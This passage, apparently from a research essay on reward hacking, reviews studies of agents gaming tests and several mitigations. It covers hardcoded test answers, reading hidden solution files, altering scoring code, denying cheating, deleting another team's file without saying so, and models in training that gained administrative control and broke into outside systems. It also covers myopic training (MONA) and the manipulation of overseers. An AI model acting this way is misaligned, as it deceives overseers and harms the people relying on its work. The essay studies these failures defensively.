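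The evidence over longer periods, or from ordinary use, is weaker. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), a tool asked eight people to rate their conversations with language models and to rate them again later. They revised some ratings after running the code or cooking the recipe they had received. This is a real-life version of the two ratings in the shop experiment, but 71 conversations rated twice are too few to establish how often people change their minds. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion chatbot service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted less contact with other people and, through that, lower well-being. But the study wasn't an experiment and 63% of the participants dropped out, so other differences between heavy and light users may explain the result, even after a statistical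 correction for the dropouts.

Sharma and colleagues cite two earlier randomised trials of sustained chatbot use. Neither found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. None of these studies trained a model on the long-term outcomes it measured.

### When the system changes what the person wants

In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people became less satisfied with their social lives because the chatbot made them feel almost as understood as other people did. The chatbot may have changed the standard by which they judged their friends. If a system can change people's standards in this way, even a rating they give long afterwards, knowing the full outcome, may not be enough to tell whether the system did well.

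Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this by letting the person's reward function, which here means how they value each action, change in response to what the system does. In their example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want it and values each showing at −100. But the first showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who values each further showing at +100. If we count doing nothing as 0, then showing him the content three times gets these scores:

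| Whose preferences count | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 | +100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +100 + 100 + 100 | +300 |

The events are the same in every row, and Bob isn't mistaken about any of them, but he would judge them differently before and after.

Scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that step seems natural, since those are the preferences he has when he experiences it, but it rewards a system for making him easier to please. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained on clicks score outcomes in roughly this way. In Bob's case, one unwelcome showing reduces the total reward by 100, and each later showing adds 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person can change only once and can't change back. If the best average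 reward after the change is higher than any available without it, causing the change is optimal over a long enough horizon.

People often understand their lives better in retrospect, which might make Bob's final preferences seem wiser. But judging by those preferences gives his original objection no weight, and a single showing is then enough to make the influence worthwhile. Hindsight ratings have the same weakness. They protect the shopper, who still wants an 8K screen when the television arrives, but not Bob, who would look back and approve. Asking him every day for a year would not help, because he would approve every day after the first, so his approval remains a bad proxy however long the horizon.

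Using Bob's initial preferences would protect him as he was at the start, but people sometimes have good reasons to change. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep showing him conspiracy content and would draw him back if he began to lose interest. Serving initial preferences can also lead to a life the person hates. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that served this ambition would keep him writing long after he wanted to stop.

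Shortening the optimisation horizon can remove one kind of harmful influence and encourage another. A system that counted only Bob's immediate reaction would not show him the content, because the first showing lowers reward by 100 and the gains come later. But Carroll and colleagues also describe a system that recommends clickbait, which gets a click now but makes the user trust later recommendations less. A system with a short horizon would choose the clickbait, while one with a longer horizon would account for the lost trust and avoid it.

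Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards. One uses the preferences the person would have developed without the system, but this gives up on helping people develop better preferences than those, and it can still serve the unhappy poet's ambition. The most cautious standard allows the system to act only if every version of the person would judge themselves at least as well off as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system must do nothing, because the original Bob objects to any showing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each standard either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be of much use.

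The numbers alone don't determine which risk a developer should take. The same numbers could apply to a child who dislikes piano lessons at first and later loves them, and many people would approve of the same influence there that seems wrong in Bob's case. In both examples someone else causes the change, although preferences can also reverse without outside influence.

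## Do agents take more shortcuts on longer tasks?

When an agent gets a single undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, training favours a hack over careful work only if the hack earns the reward more reliably. Longer tasks could make that more likely. Suppose an agent that works carefully gets each part of a program right 98% of the time, and the program passes its tests only if every part is right. Careful work then passes 82% of the time with 10 parts, but only 36% with 50. A hack that passes 80% of the time at any length is more reliable than careful work for programs with 12 or more parts, so training on tasks that long would reinforce the hack.

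Several research groups have tested the effect of task length by giving trained models tasks where shortcuts are possible and counting how often the models take them. They have measured length in lines of code, rounds of revision, steps in a chain of tasks, or games played in a row.

### METR's warning about frontier models

In June 2025 METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported that recent models were gaming its tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did so in 30% of its runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, according to *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026). *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test with four scenarios, found that o3 was the most prone to such behaviour and often did it against its instructions.

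METR tested different wordings of the instructions, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results. With the original wording, the model reward hacked in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%. "Please do not reward hack" lowered it to 70%, as did a longer appeal that told the model its work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked it not to take shortcuts. The rate was highest, at 95%, when the instructions asked the model to use only methods the task's designer likely intended.

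These shortcuts are hard to explain as misunderstandings of what the designer wanted. Some models spell out their plan to take one in their reasoning. Rogero quotes a passage, ending with "Let's hack," in which an OpenAI model in training notices that a test uses empty input and plans to report success whenever the input is empty.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is not a reliable way to check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating on cybersecurity tasks in all five frontier models it tested, and that most would not admit it when asked. Whether such models seek reward itself is a separate question. METR's comparison does not show the effect of task length, because it changed only the instructions.

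### Thirty programs with hidden tests

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of length most directly. Coding agents had to write 30 programs from scratch, ranging from a parser for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The reference programs, which pass every test, are about 1,500 lines of code for the parser and about 110,000 for the kernel.

The agent received a written specification, some starter code and a set of visible tests, each of which checked a single feature. The researchers kept a second set hidden, which combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can select rows, join two tables and group the results, while a hidden test runs one query that does all three. The specification already required such combinations, so a program that met it would pass both sets. The measure of reward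 hacking is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed.

The experiment covered about 2,000 runs with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and several open models. In each run, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent to revise its code and used the visible test scores to choose which version to build on. These scores therefore served as a reward, although no model was being trained.

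Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever the size of the program, but the gap grew with size. At the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, it grew by 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. (The paper's summary gives 28 and the main text 27.) The average gap also grew, but Zhao and colleagues don't give a rate for it.

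The fit is loose, with code size accounting for about a fifth of the variation (R-squared = 0.21). Some small programs had features that interacted in difficult ways, and some large ones divided into independent parts. But the worst gaps differed more clearly with size. The worst was 21 points among programs below 10,000 lines and 100 points among those above 25,000 lines, where one program passed every visible test and no hidden ones.

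Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gap grows because the ways in which features can interact multiply much faster than the features themselves. Ten features form 45 pairs, and 40 features form 780. The visible tests did not keep pace even with the code:

| Size of reference program | Tasks | Average lines | Average number of visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
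| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

The longest tasks therefore had about a ninth as many visible tests per line as the shortest, so the experiment can't separate the effect of task length from the effect of sparser testing. Real projects may well follow the same pattern. The researchers could have run the hidden tests at submission, so a wide gap here comes from the proxy rather than from reward that stopped counting too early.

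### Gaming the tests or failing at the task

A program can also fail hidden tests because the agent lacked the skill to write a better program. Making forty features work together is harder than making each work alone, so an honest agent at the limit of its ability would also pass a larger share of the visible tests than of the hidden ones. Weaker models passed almost as many visible tests as stronger models but far fewer hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that weaker models hack more, but limited skill would produce the same scores.

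The gap can also miss failure altogether. Some agents produced C compilers that didn't work at all and so had a gap of zero.

Individual programs give better evidence. On the C compiler task, Codex wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and submitted a program that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The final hidden-test score of zero therefore wasn't due to inability. The outer program discarded the real compiler because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

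Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents built features that worked on their own but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but 35% of the hidden ones because its grouping code couldn't recognise columns from a join of two tables. Zhao and colleagues don't regard this as deliberate.

To find out whether agents could have done better, one experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set and kept the hidden tests the same. If an agent has the skill but no incentive to use it, the gap between its visible and hidden test scores should shrink. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, so most of it came from what the original tests had left out. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to meet conflicting demands. It barely changed on several other tasks, which suggests that the agents found the combinations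 too hard.

A much larger program had a smaller gap. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler of 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, using a separate collection of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues ran their own tests on the compiler, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. That gap of 14.5 points compares with a median of 55 for one group of agents working alone on the same task. Nearly all of the compiler's failures came from accepting invalid programs that it should have rejected, and the tests used to develop it had covered only valid ones. The compiler's parts worked together despite its size, but Claude had human help and far more tests than the other agents.

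The results on code size are thus good evidence that a perfect score on visible tests means less for a large program than for a small one, but much weaker evidence that agents become more inclined to cheat as programs grow.

### More rounds of revision

Researchers can also lengthen the work without changing the task. In the 30-program experiment, more rounds of revision did not close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst runs became worse. Zhao and colleagues found a larger change in an earlier experiment, in which three models tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The public score measured the speed of the kernel alone, while the private score measured how quickly a whole AI model trained when it used the kernel. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if it improved the public score but not the private one. The difference between the success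 rates on the two scores rose from 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps to 57.8 after 100.

The count includes some legitimate work, because a kernel that really is faster may not speed up a system whose delays lie elsewhere. The tasks stayed the same throughout, so greater difficulty can't explain the rise. A more likely cause is selection, because the search favours whatever has the best public score at every step, and as genuine improvements run out, more of the gains come from flaws in the measure. A developer who lets an agent revise its work a hundred times against the same tests should expect this even if the agent's habits never change.

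### Chains of dependent steps

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured length in steps and looked for shortcuts in the record of what agents did rather than inferring them from failed tests. The 13 models, most from 2024 and 2025, worked on office-like tasks such as cleaning data or searching logs. A program flagged a run if the agent took answers from files outside the task, altered the scoring code or made up an intermediate result. In one log search, an o3 agent found a leftover index containing the answers and finished in two tool calls, compared with about eight for the honest route.

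Exploit rates on separate tasks ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then linked tasks into chains, where each step needed the output of the steps before it. Shortcuts were rare in chains of one or two steps and somewhat more common in chains of three or four. They rose sharply at five steps, then levelled off or dipped slightly at six and seven.

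The exploit rate would rise somewhat with chain length even if agents behaved the same way at every step, because a chain counts as exploited if it contains a single exploit. If each step carried an independent 2% chance of an exploit, the rate would be about 4% for two steps, 8% for four, 10% for five and 13% for seven. The observed rate doesn't rise this steadily, but jumps at five steps and then levels off.

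Thaman attributes the jump to the content of the fifth step. In the first four steps, agents can check their own results, for example by counting records. The fifth is the first step where the grader uses data the agent can't see, such as a hidden test set for a predictive model. An agent that can't tell whether honest work will pass may have more reason to produce something that only looks finished. If so, a two-step task with a hidden check could lead to more shortcuts than a six-step task without one.

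The jump is based on a small sample. Each model attempted five chains of each length, and the average exploit rate at length five was 8.1%, equivalent to about five chains out of 65. The evidence is stronger for a general rise than for its exact shape, because a set of smaller tasks showed a similar trend at lower rates.

### When one hack leads to another

Keeping a memory of earlier work has another effect on agents. Roth and colleagues gave models text-based games and a simulated file system with planted opportunities to cheat. For example, a file might contain the solution, and the system recorded whether the model opened it. This means no judge has to decide whether the model cheated, though a model might occasionally open a file for some reason other than cheating.

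In one experiment, three models each completed 20 runs of ten consecutive games of Wordle, a puzzle in which the player has a few guesses to find a five-letter word. Within each run, the models remembered all the earlier games. They often played several games before first reading the solution file, but once they had read it, they almost always read it again. Two other models never cheated in this set-up.

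This pattern alone could make shortcuts more common in long runs. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of finding a hack in each game and, once it finds one, uses it in every game from then on. It would cheat in 10% of first games and 65% of tenth games, even though its chance of finding the hack never changed.

The behavior that Roth and colleagues call "addictive" hacking has plainer explanations. A model that has found the file can go straight to it next time, so cheating has become easier. The runs that contain a first hack may also be those where the model was more likely to cheat from the start.

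*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gets around both explanations because the experimenter decided what each agent saw. The 17 experiments involved more than 20,000 agents running on six frontier models. Some agents saw a record in which a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and others saw an empty record. All of them then received a new problem and an empty record, so they no longer had the earlier cheat to copy. Of the agents that had seen the accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. Although the agents saw a teammate's cheat rather than their own, the result supports the idea that a cheat in an agent's memory makes further cheating more likely. Rejecting the cheat was only a partial remedy, since 34% of agents still cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

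The games also help to separate length from difficulty. Roth and colleagues made three of them harder in five stages, and hacking increased at each stage for most models and games. They made two of the games harder by requiring more moves, and the third, Wordle, harder by allowing fewer guesses, which shortens the game. The researchers show one model's reasoning moving towards the hack in Wordle as well. In all three games, the chance of winning honestly fell as the difficulty rose.

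### Training, opportunity and strength

The type of training seems to matter more than task length. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero share the same design and initial training on text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on example answers and R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone. On the same tasks, Thaman found exploit rates of 0.6% for V3 and 13.9% for R1-Zero. The rest of their later training also differs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models show a similar pattern, with rates of 0.9% for GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, which had much more reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to high rates, since the two Claude models that scored 0% were also trained with it.

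Agents also take fewer shortcuts when they have less opportunity. Thaman repeated the tests after protecting the scoring code, limiting which files agents could read and checking each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. Task success hardly changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so agents that could no longer cheat mostly did the work. Roth and colleagues likewise found less hacking when the hack was harder to carry out. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) has since extended their method to realistic coding tasks.

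The evidence on stronger models conflicts. Rogero cites two studies in which more capable models generally hacked more, though each had one developer's models as an exception. The finding from the 30 programs was the opposite. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model on its software tasks. METR uses these tasks to estimate the length of the tasks a model can complete, but it didn't consider Sol's results a robust measure of the model's abilities. A model that cheats on long tasks can seem able to do longer work than it can.

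In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often different agents cheat in the same 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting this. Across the scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Among Google's models, the rate was 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These averages show that the choice of model matters, but they don't distinguish long tasks from short ones.

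Low rates of shortcuts on set tasks may not carry over to agents that run for weeks. Rogero recounts how OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software system for more than two months, at first to pass messages to each other and later to gain administrative control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July 2026. It fixed the weaknesses and continued training, but within days the models found another way to communicate. They then broke into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The long period gave the models time to build on earlier exploits, and continued training could reinforce the ones that worked. Without a shorter run for comparison, we can't tell from this incident how much the length of time contributed.

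Thaman's comparison of standard and hard versions of the same tasks comes closest to a controlled test of length. Both versions offered the same shortcuts, but the median honest solution took 12 tool calls in the standard version and 23 in the hard one. Exploit rates rose for all 13 models, by between 1.2 and 8.4 percentage points. Two Claude models that had never cheated on the standard versions occasionally cheated on the hard ones, though for any single model an increase that small could be chance. Besides requiring more steps, the hard versions had larger data, tighter limits on time and memory, and misleading files. Agents therefore take more shortcuts when honest work becomes both longer and harder. None of these experiments made a task longer while keeping each step equally easy, equally well tested and equally open to cheating, so they don't prove that length alone has an effect.

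## Can rewarding one step at a time prevent multi-step reward hacking?

In a long task, an agent can use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. Ordinary training encourages this because the return for an early action includes every reward that follows it in the episode. Developers could remove this incentive with myopic training, which reinforces each step only for the reward that step earns. But then the agent would have no reason to begin useful work whose reward comes later, such as the sound work worth 10 after 20 steps.

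In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues proposed Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA) to prevent multi-step reward hacking. MONA trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its current step. That reward includes an overseer's rating of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task, given before the overseer sees the outcome. The overseer can be a person or another model.

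MONA targets only multi-step reward hacking, in which the agent needs at least two steps together to get the high return. A step usually ends when the agent receives a reward or a response from its environment, so it might be one reply in a conversation or one submission of code. If the billing agent submits code that recognises the five customers in the tests, the hack takes only one step. It takes two if the agent first writes tests that are too easy and then submits code that passes only because of them.

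### What training counts under MONA

When an agent takes action a_i in state s_i, ordinary training reinforces the action by its return, r_i + γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) and so on. MONA replaces this sum with two terms:

r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).

The first term, r^I, is the immediate reward, which is often 0 in the middle of a task. The second, r^A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Leaving out the later rewards has the same effect as setting gamma to 0.

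Suppose an agent writes tests in its first step and code in its second. An overseer gives 0.10 for thorough tests and 0.08 for easy ones. The agent's code would then pass 70% of the thorough tests, for a reward of 0.70, or all of the easy ones, for a reward of 1. With gamma at 1, ordinary training credits the first step with 0.80 for thorough tests and 1.08 for easy ones, so it favours easy tests. MONA credits the first step with only the overseer's 0.10 or 0.08, so it favours thorough tests. This works even if the overseer doesn't notice that easy tests are the start of a hack, as long as it rates them slightly lower.

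To apply the method, developers split each recorded run into single-step episodes, add the approval to the reward, and train with their usual algorithm. Most methods for training agents on long tasks, such as *EPO* (2025), instead give every turn credit for the final result. Training a chatbot on ratings of single replies is already much closer to MONA, as its co-developer David Lindner points out in an interview, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (Filan, 2025).

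Approval can also account for events after the task ends. An engineer who sees the billing agent copy a tax rate into forty places can mark the edit down without waiting for January. Unlike potential-based shaping, MONA doesn't later cancel the added reward, so it can make up for a short horizon if the overseer foresees the problem.

### What the agent could gain by controlling

Farquhar and colleagues make the argument precise with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The nodes are the agent's decision, the states of the environment, and the rewards that count towards the objective. The agent has a control incentive on a node if it could score higher by controlling that node directly. This is true exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through the node to a reward that counts.

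Theorem 3.1 in the MONA paper compares agents' incentives when they choose action a_i, which leads to state s_i in the diagram. An agent trained under MONA has a control incentive on s_i, its immediate reward and its approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from s_i to the end of the episode.

The proof follows the arrows. In ordinary training, the action affects the reward at any later step j through the path

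a_i → s_i → s_(i+1) → ... → s_j → r_j,

and r_j counts towards the objective. Under MONA the only paths to a reward that counts are a_i → s_i → r^I_i and a_i → s_i → r^A_i. The action still affects later states, but nothing that happens in those states changes how training reinforces it.

The theorem is about what the training objective rewards, so it doesn't guarantee how a trained model will behave. A model may plan ahead for reasons unrelated to the objective. It can also stumble into a multi-step hack if the first step happens to earn a good reward by itself and a later step exploits that step. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, but they couldn't prove that MONA rules out any particular class of accidental hacks. Under the theorem, the agent also still has an incentive to control its own approval, for instance by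 persuading the overseer that a useless step is a good one.

### From approval-directed agents to process supervision

The idea of training on approval goes back at least to 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents. Such an agent takes the action that a human overseer would rate highest after considering it at length. It makes a decision only if both the agent and the overseer think it looks good, so the less able of the two limits its performance, but Christiano expected its failures to be milder. An overseer who rated actions carelessly would get a careless agent, whereas an agent pursuing a slightly wrong goal might work hard against its user and hide the problem.

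A second precursor to MONA is process supervision, which gives feedback on each step of a solution as well as on the final answer. Lindner told Filan that some researchers originally used the term for what MONA now does, but that its meaning has since changed. It now usually means rewarding individual steps while still training the agent to maximise the sum of those rewards. Under that training, a step that looks acceptable but makes a later hack possible still earns credit for the hack. In all of MONA's main experiments, the ordinary agents hacked even though they received the same rewards for individual steps as the MONA agents.

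### An agent that writes its own tests

The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, and 1,149 short programming problems, 500 of them held out for evaluation. In the first step, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem. Another copy of the model scored each test on whether its input was valid and its expected answer correct, but was not told to check whether the tests covered the whole problem. In the second step, the agent wrote code, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the code passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test-writing score counted a tenth as much as the coding reward.

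The setting represents tasks where developers cannot independently check the work and rely on the agent for part of the evaluation. But the researchers had their own reliable tests, which they kept out of training and used to measure the code's actual quality.

The agent given ordinary training began writing narrower tests after 300 to 400 steps, before the hacking was clear from the reward. Asked for a program that capitalises the first and last letter of every word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent submitted code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA agents earned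 less training reward but did better on the researchers' own tests.

Filan asked why the MONA agent didn't write trivial tests too, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the scoring model probably also gave higher scores to more thorough tests, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. The team never tried a scorer that judged correctness alone. Training with such a scorer would not favour either kind of test, so the result would depend on what the model tended to write before training. Higher scores for thoroughness may well explain why the MONA agent's tests were good, but they can't explain the difference between the two agents, because both had the same scorer.

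The experiment was also artificial because the researchers told Gemini that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions. Gemini could already solve problems like these, so they lowered its starting performance to give training room to improve it.

In a second experiment, an agent was told to summarise loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject each one from its summary alone. The data was invented, and nationality predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the agent's decisions depended on nationality, even though a monitor found almost no mention of it in the summaries. With MONA, the agent achieved roughly the best score possible without using nationality.

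### Blocking the camera

Both of those tasks had only two steps. To study longer plans, Farquhar and colleagues used a simulated four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole. The agent receives a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move, and the episode ends when a camera sees a box enter. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole unseen, and then push in the first. If the intended solution took 8 moves and the hack took 20, the intended solution would earn 0.92 and the hack would earn 1.80.

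The researchers varied the horizon, meaning the number of steps of real reward that counted in training, from one step to the whole episode. They used approval in place of reward from later steps. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, the agent blocked the camera more often.

With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizon gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all.

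The MONA paper also tested whether the method worked only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack. Training started with an agent that always blocked the camera. Under MONA, the agent stopped doing this and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed.

The approval in these experiments was unusually good. The researchers wrote down the reward they wanted, which was 1 for the first box and −1 for each later box, and solved the task perfectly for that reward. They then based approval on how well this solution would do from each position. On a hard task, an overseer would have no such solution to consult, and a developer who could write down the right reward would have less need for MONA.

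### Why approval must not look at outcomes

Rewarding one step at a time can fail to prevent multi-step reward hacking if the overseer, knowing that predictions can be wrong, waits to see what each step leads to before approving it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a separate model that training did not change made the decision, and the reward for that decision was used as the approval for the summary. Although training still counted only one step, the agent soon learned to write summaries that led the other model to decide by nationality.

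The diagram shows why the method fails when approval depends on a later outcome. Arrows then run from later states to the approval, so the agent's action can again affect, through those states, a reward it is trained to maximize. Cutting off later rewards doesn't help if the overseer includes them in the current one.

For this reason Farquhar and colleagues prefer foresight to hindsight, even though hindsight ratings protected the television shoppers. They also exclude many automatic methods of assigning credit on long tasks, which estimate the value of a step from how attempts turned out. They describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety:

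| How the overseer rates a step | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predict whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Rejects plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predict how useful it will be if the agent continues | Undervalues steps whose benefit the overseer can't see |
| Ask a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
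| Finish the task in a simulator and use the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish in a simulator and use the result | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
| Let the agent finish the real task and use the result | Equivalent to ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments with language models. The order of the options is based mostly on argument. The loan experiment tested something close to the fourth option, but nobody has measured how quickly safety declines from one row to the next.

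### An overseer that has to learn

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) studies this question on the board with the camera. It first confirms the original contrast using data DeepMind had released, without repeating the long training runs. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7%. With ideal approval, the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task in 99.9% of cases.

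Heath then replaced the ideal approval with a learned overseer made of two simple models trained on recorded behaviour. One predicted whether an action would lead to the intended result, and the other predicted whether it would lead to a hack. Approval was the difference between the two predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of cases.

These results are weak evidence about whether a learned overseer is safe. The run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath ran most set-ups only once. Blocking the camera and then pushing in two boxes takes more skill than pushing in one, so an agent that usually fails at the easier task may simply lack the skill to hack. Longer training might make it competent, or might bring the hacking back.

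Evidence from language models is just as limited. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for realistic demonstrations but had not achieved them, partly because the agents available when they began were too weak to explore sensible strategies. The team also built an auction, expecting ordinary training to teach two bidders to take turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried various ways of coordinating but never settled on one, so there was no hack for MONA to prevent.

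No one appears to have published a test of MONA on a larger language model since. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists MONA among the remedies for deception by agents. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) leaves multi-turn reward hacking to future work and suggests that it may become more pronounced as agents learn to exploit rewards through a series of actions.

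### Hacks that fit inside one step

MONA does nothing to prevent a hack that needs only one step, such as telling a user what they want to hear. In the coding experiment, agents sometimes wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with the penalty for long code. But returning a list unchanged takes less code than sorting it, so the penalty probably also made the trivial tests more attractive to the ordinary agent.

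Single-step hacks can make up much of a model's reward hacking even when training covers a whole conversation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a chat model that learned to raise its score with habits such as asking several questions at once. The model developed some of these habits whether training covered single replies or several turns. Removing later rewards would leave the incentive for such habits in place, because each reply earns a high score by itself.

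Farquhar and colleagues reply that overseers can detect and prevent single-step hacks more easily. With fewer steps, an agent has fewer ways to mislead the overseer and is less likely to reach situations that no human understands. These advantages depend on the length of the step. Lindner suggests that an agent that now works for a day before it is evaluated might instead work for an hour before the overseer judges whether its approach was sound. The step should be as long as possible without giving the agent room to do serious harm or deceive the overseer. More capable agents can do more in an hour, so the safe length shrinks as agents improve. Nobody knows how short it would have to be for an agent far more capable than people.

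### Can a myopic agent still manipulate its overseer?

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that myopic training, which rewards one step at a time, adds little safety, because a supervisor who looks far enough ahead to be useful can also be manipulated by what they foresee. In Ngo's example, an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor rates each paragraph by how well they expect the finished book to sell. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict what the agent will write next. If the agent plans to include persuasive propaganda, a supervisor who predicts the book in enough detail will be exposed to it and may give the opening a higher rating. A supervisor who can't predict in such detail would avoid the propaganda, but Ngo doubts that they could train an agent to build a rocket, which requires knowing months ahead which bolts will be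 needed.

Lindner accepts that a manipulative strategy could be optimal under MONA, but thinks training is unlikely to find it, since every early step would have to win approval by itself. Filan responded with the example of an agent that makes chemicals and accidentally produces a slightly intoxicating one. The overseer expects to enjoy it and approve of it later, so they approve now, and training pushes the agent towards stronger versions. Lindner did not object to the logic and questioned only how often something like this would happen.

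Lindner and Filan agreed that MONA fails when the overseer can predict the high reward but not the bad means of getting it. If the overseer doesn't foresee the reward, they give the first step of the hack no extra approval, and if they foresee both the reward and how the agent will get it, they disapprove. Lindner thinks a person who simply thinks a plan through will rarely foresee the reward without the means, though a prediction market could produce this combination. Filan suggested it could also arise when the agent hands the work to a company or a program whose goal the overseer can check but whose methods they can't predict.

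Ngo also has a mathematical argument. For any approval function M, there is an ordinary reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. An agent that maximises its long-term return from R should choose the same actions as one that maximises M a step at a time. Myopia by itself therefore makes no difference to which behaviour is optimal.

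The equivalence holds only if the agent can't influence how it is scored, as Ngo acknowledges. If an agent can reach a state where its scores are inflated, ordinary training rewards it for going there, but myopic training does not. Ngo thought agents were unlikely to discover such tampering by chance during training if developers took basic precautions. That view has become less plausible since OpenAI's models broke into outside systems during training.

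### Good plans that no overseer would approve

MONA also discourages good strategies if the overseer can't see why they are good. Move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol is the standard example. The move at first looked like a blunder to top players, who later recognised it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think that an agent trained under MONA would find it very hard to learn such a move.

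The agent can still outperform its overseer. If approval measures how well an expert would do after each action, the resulting agent provably earns at least as much reward on average as the expert. At every step it can choose the action after which the expert would do best, even if the expert wouldn't have thought of it. Lindner often recognises good research proposals that he couldn't have come up with himself, and he expects overseers of AI agents to recognise good actions in the same way.

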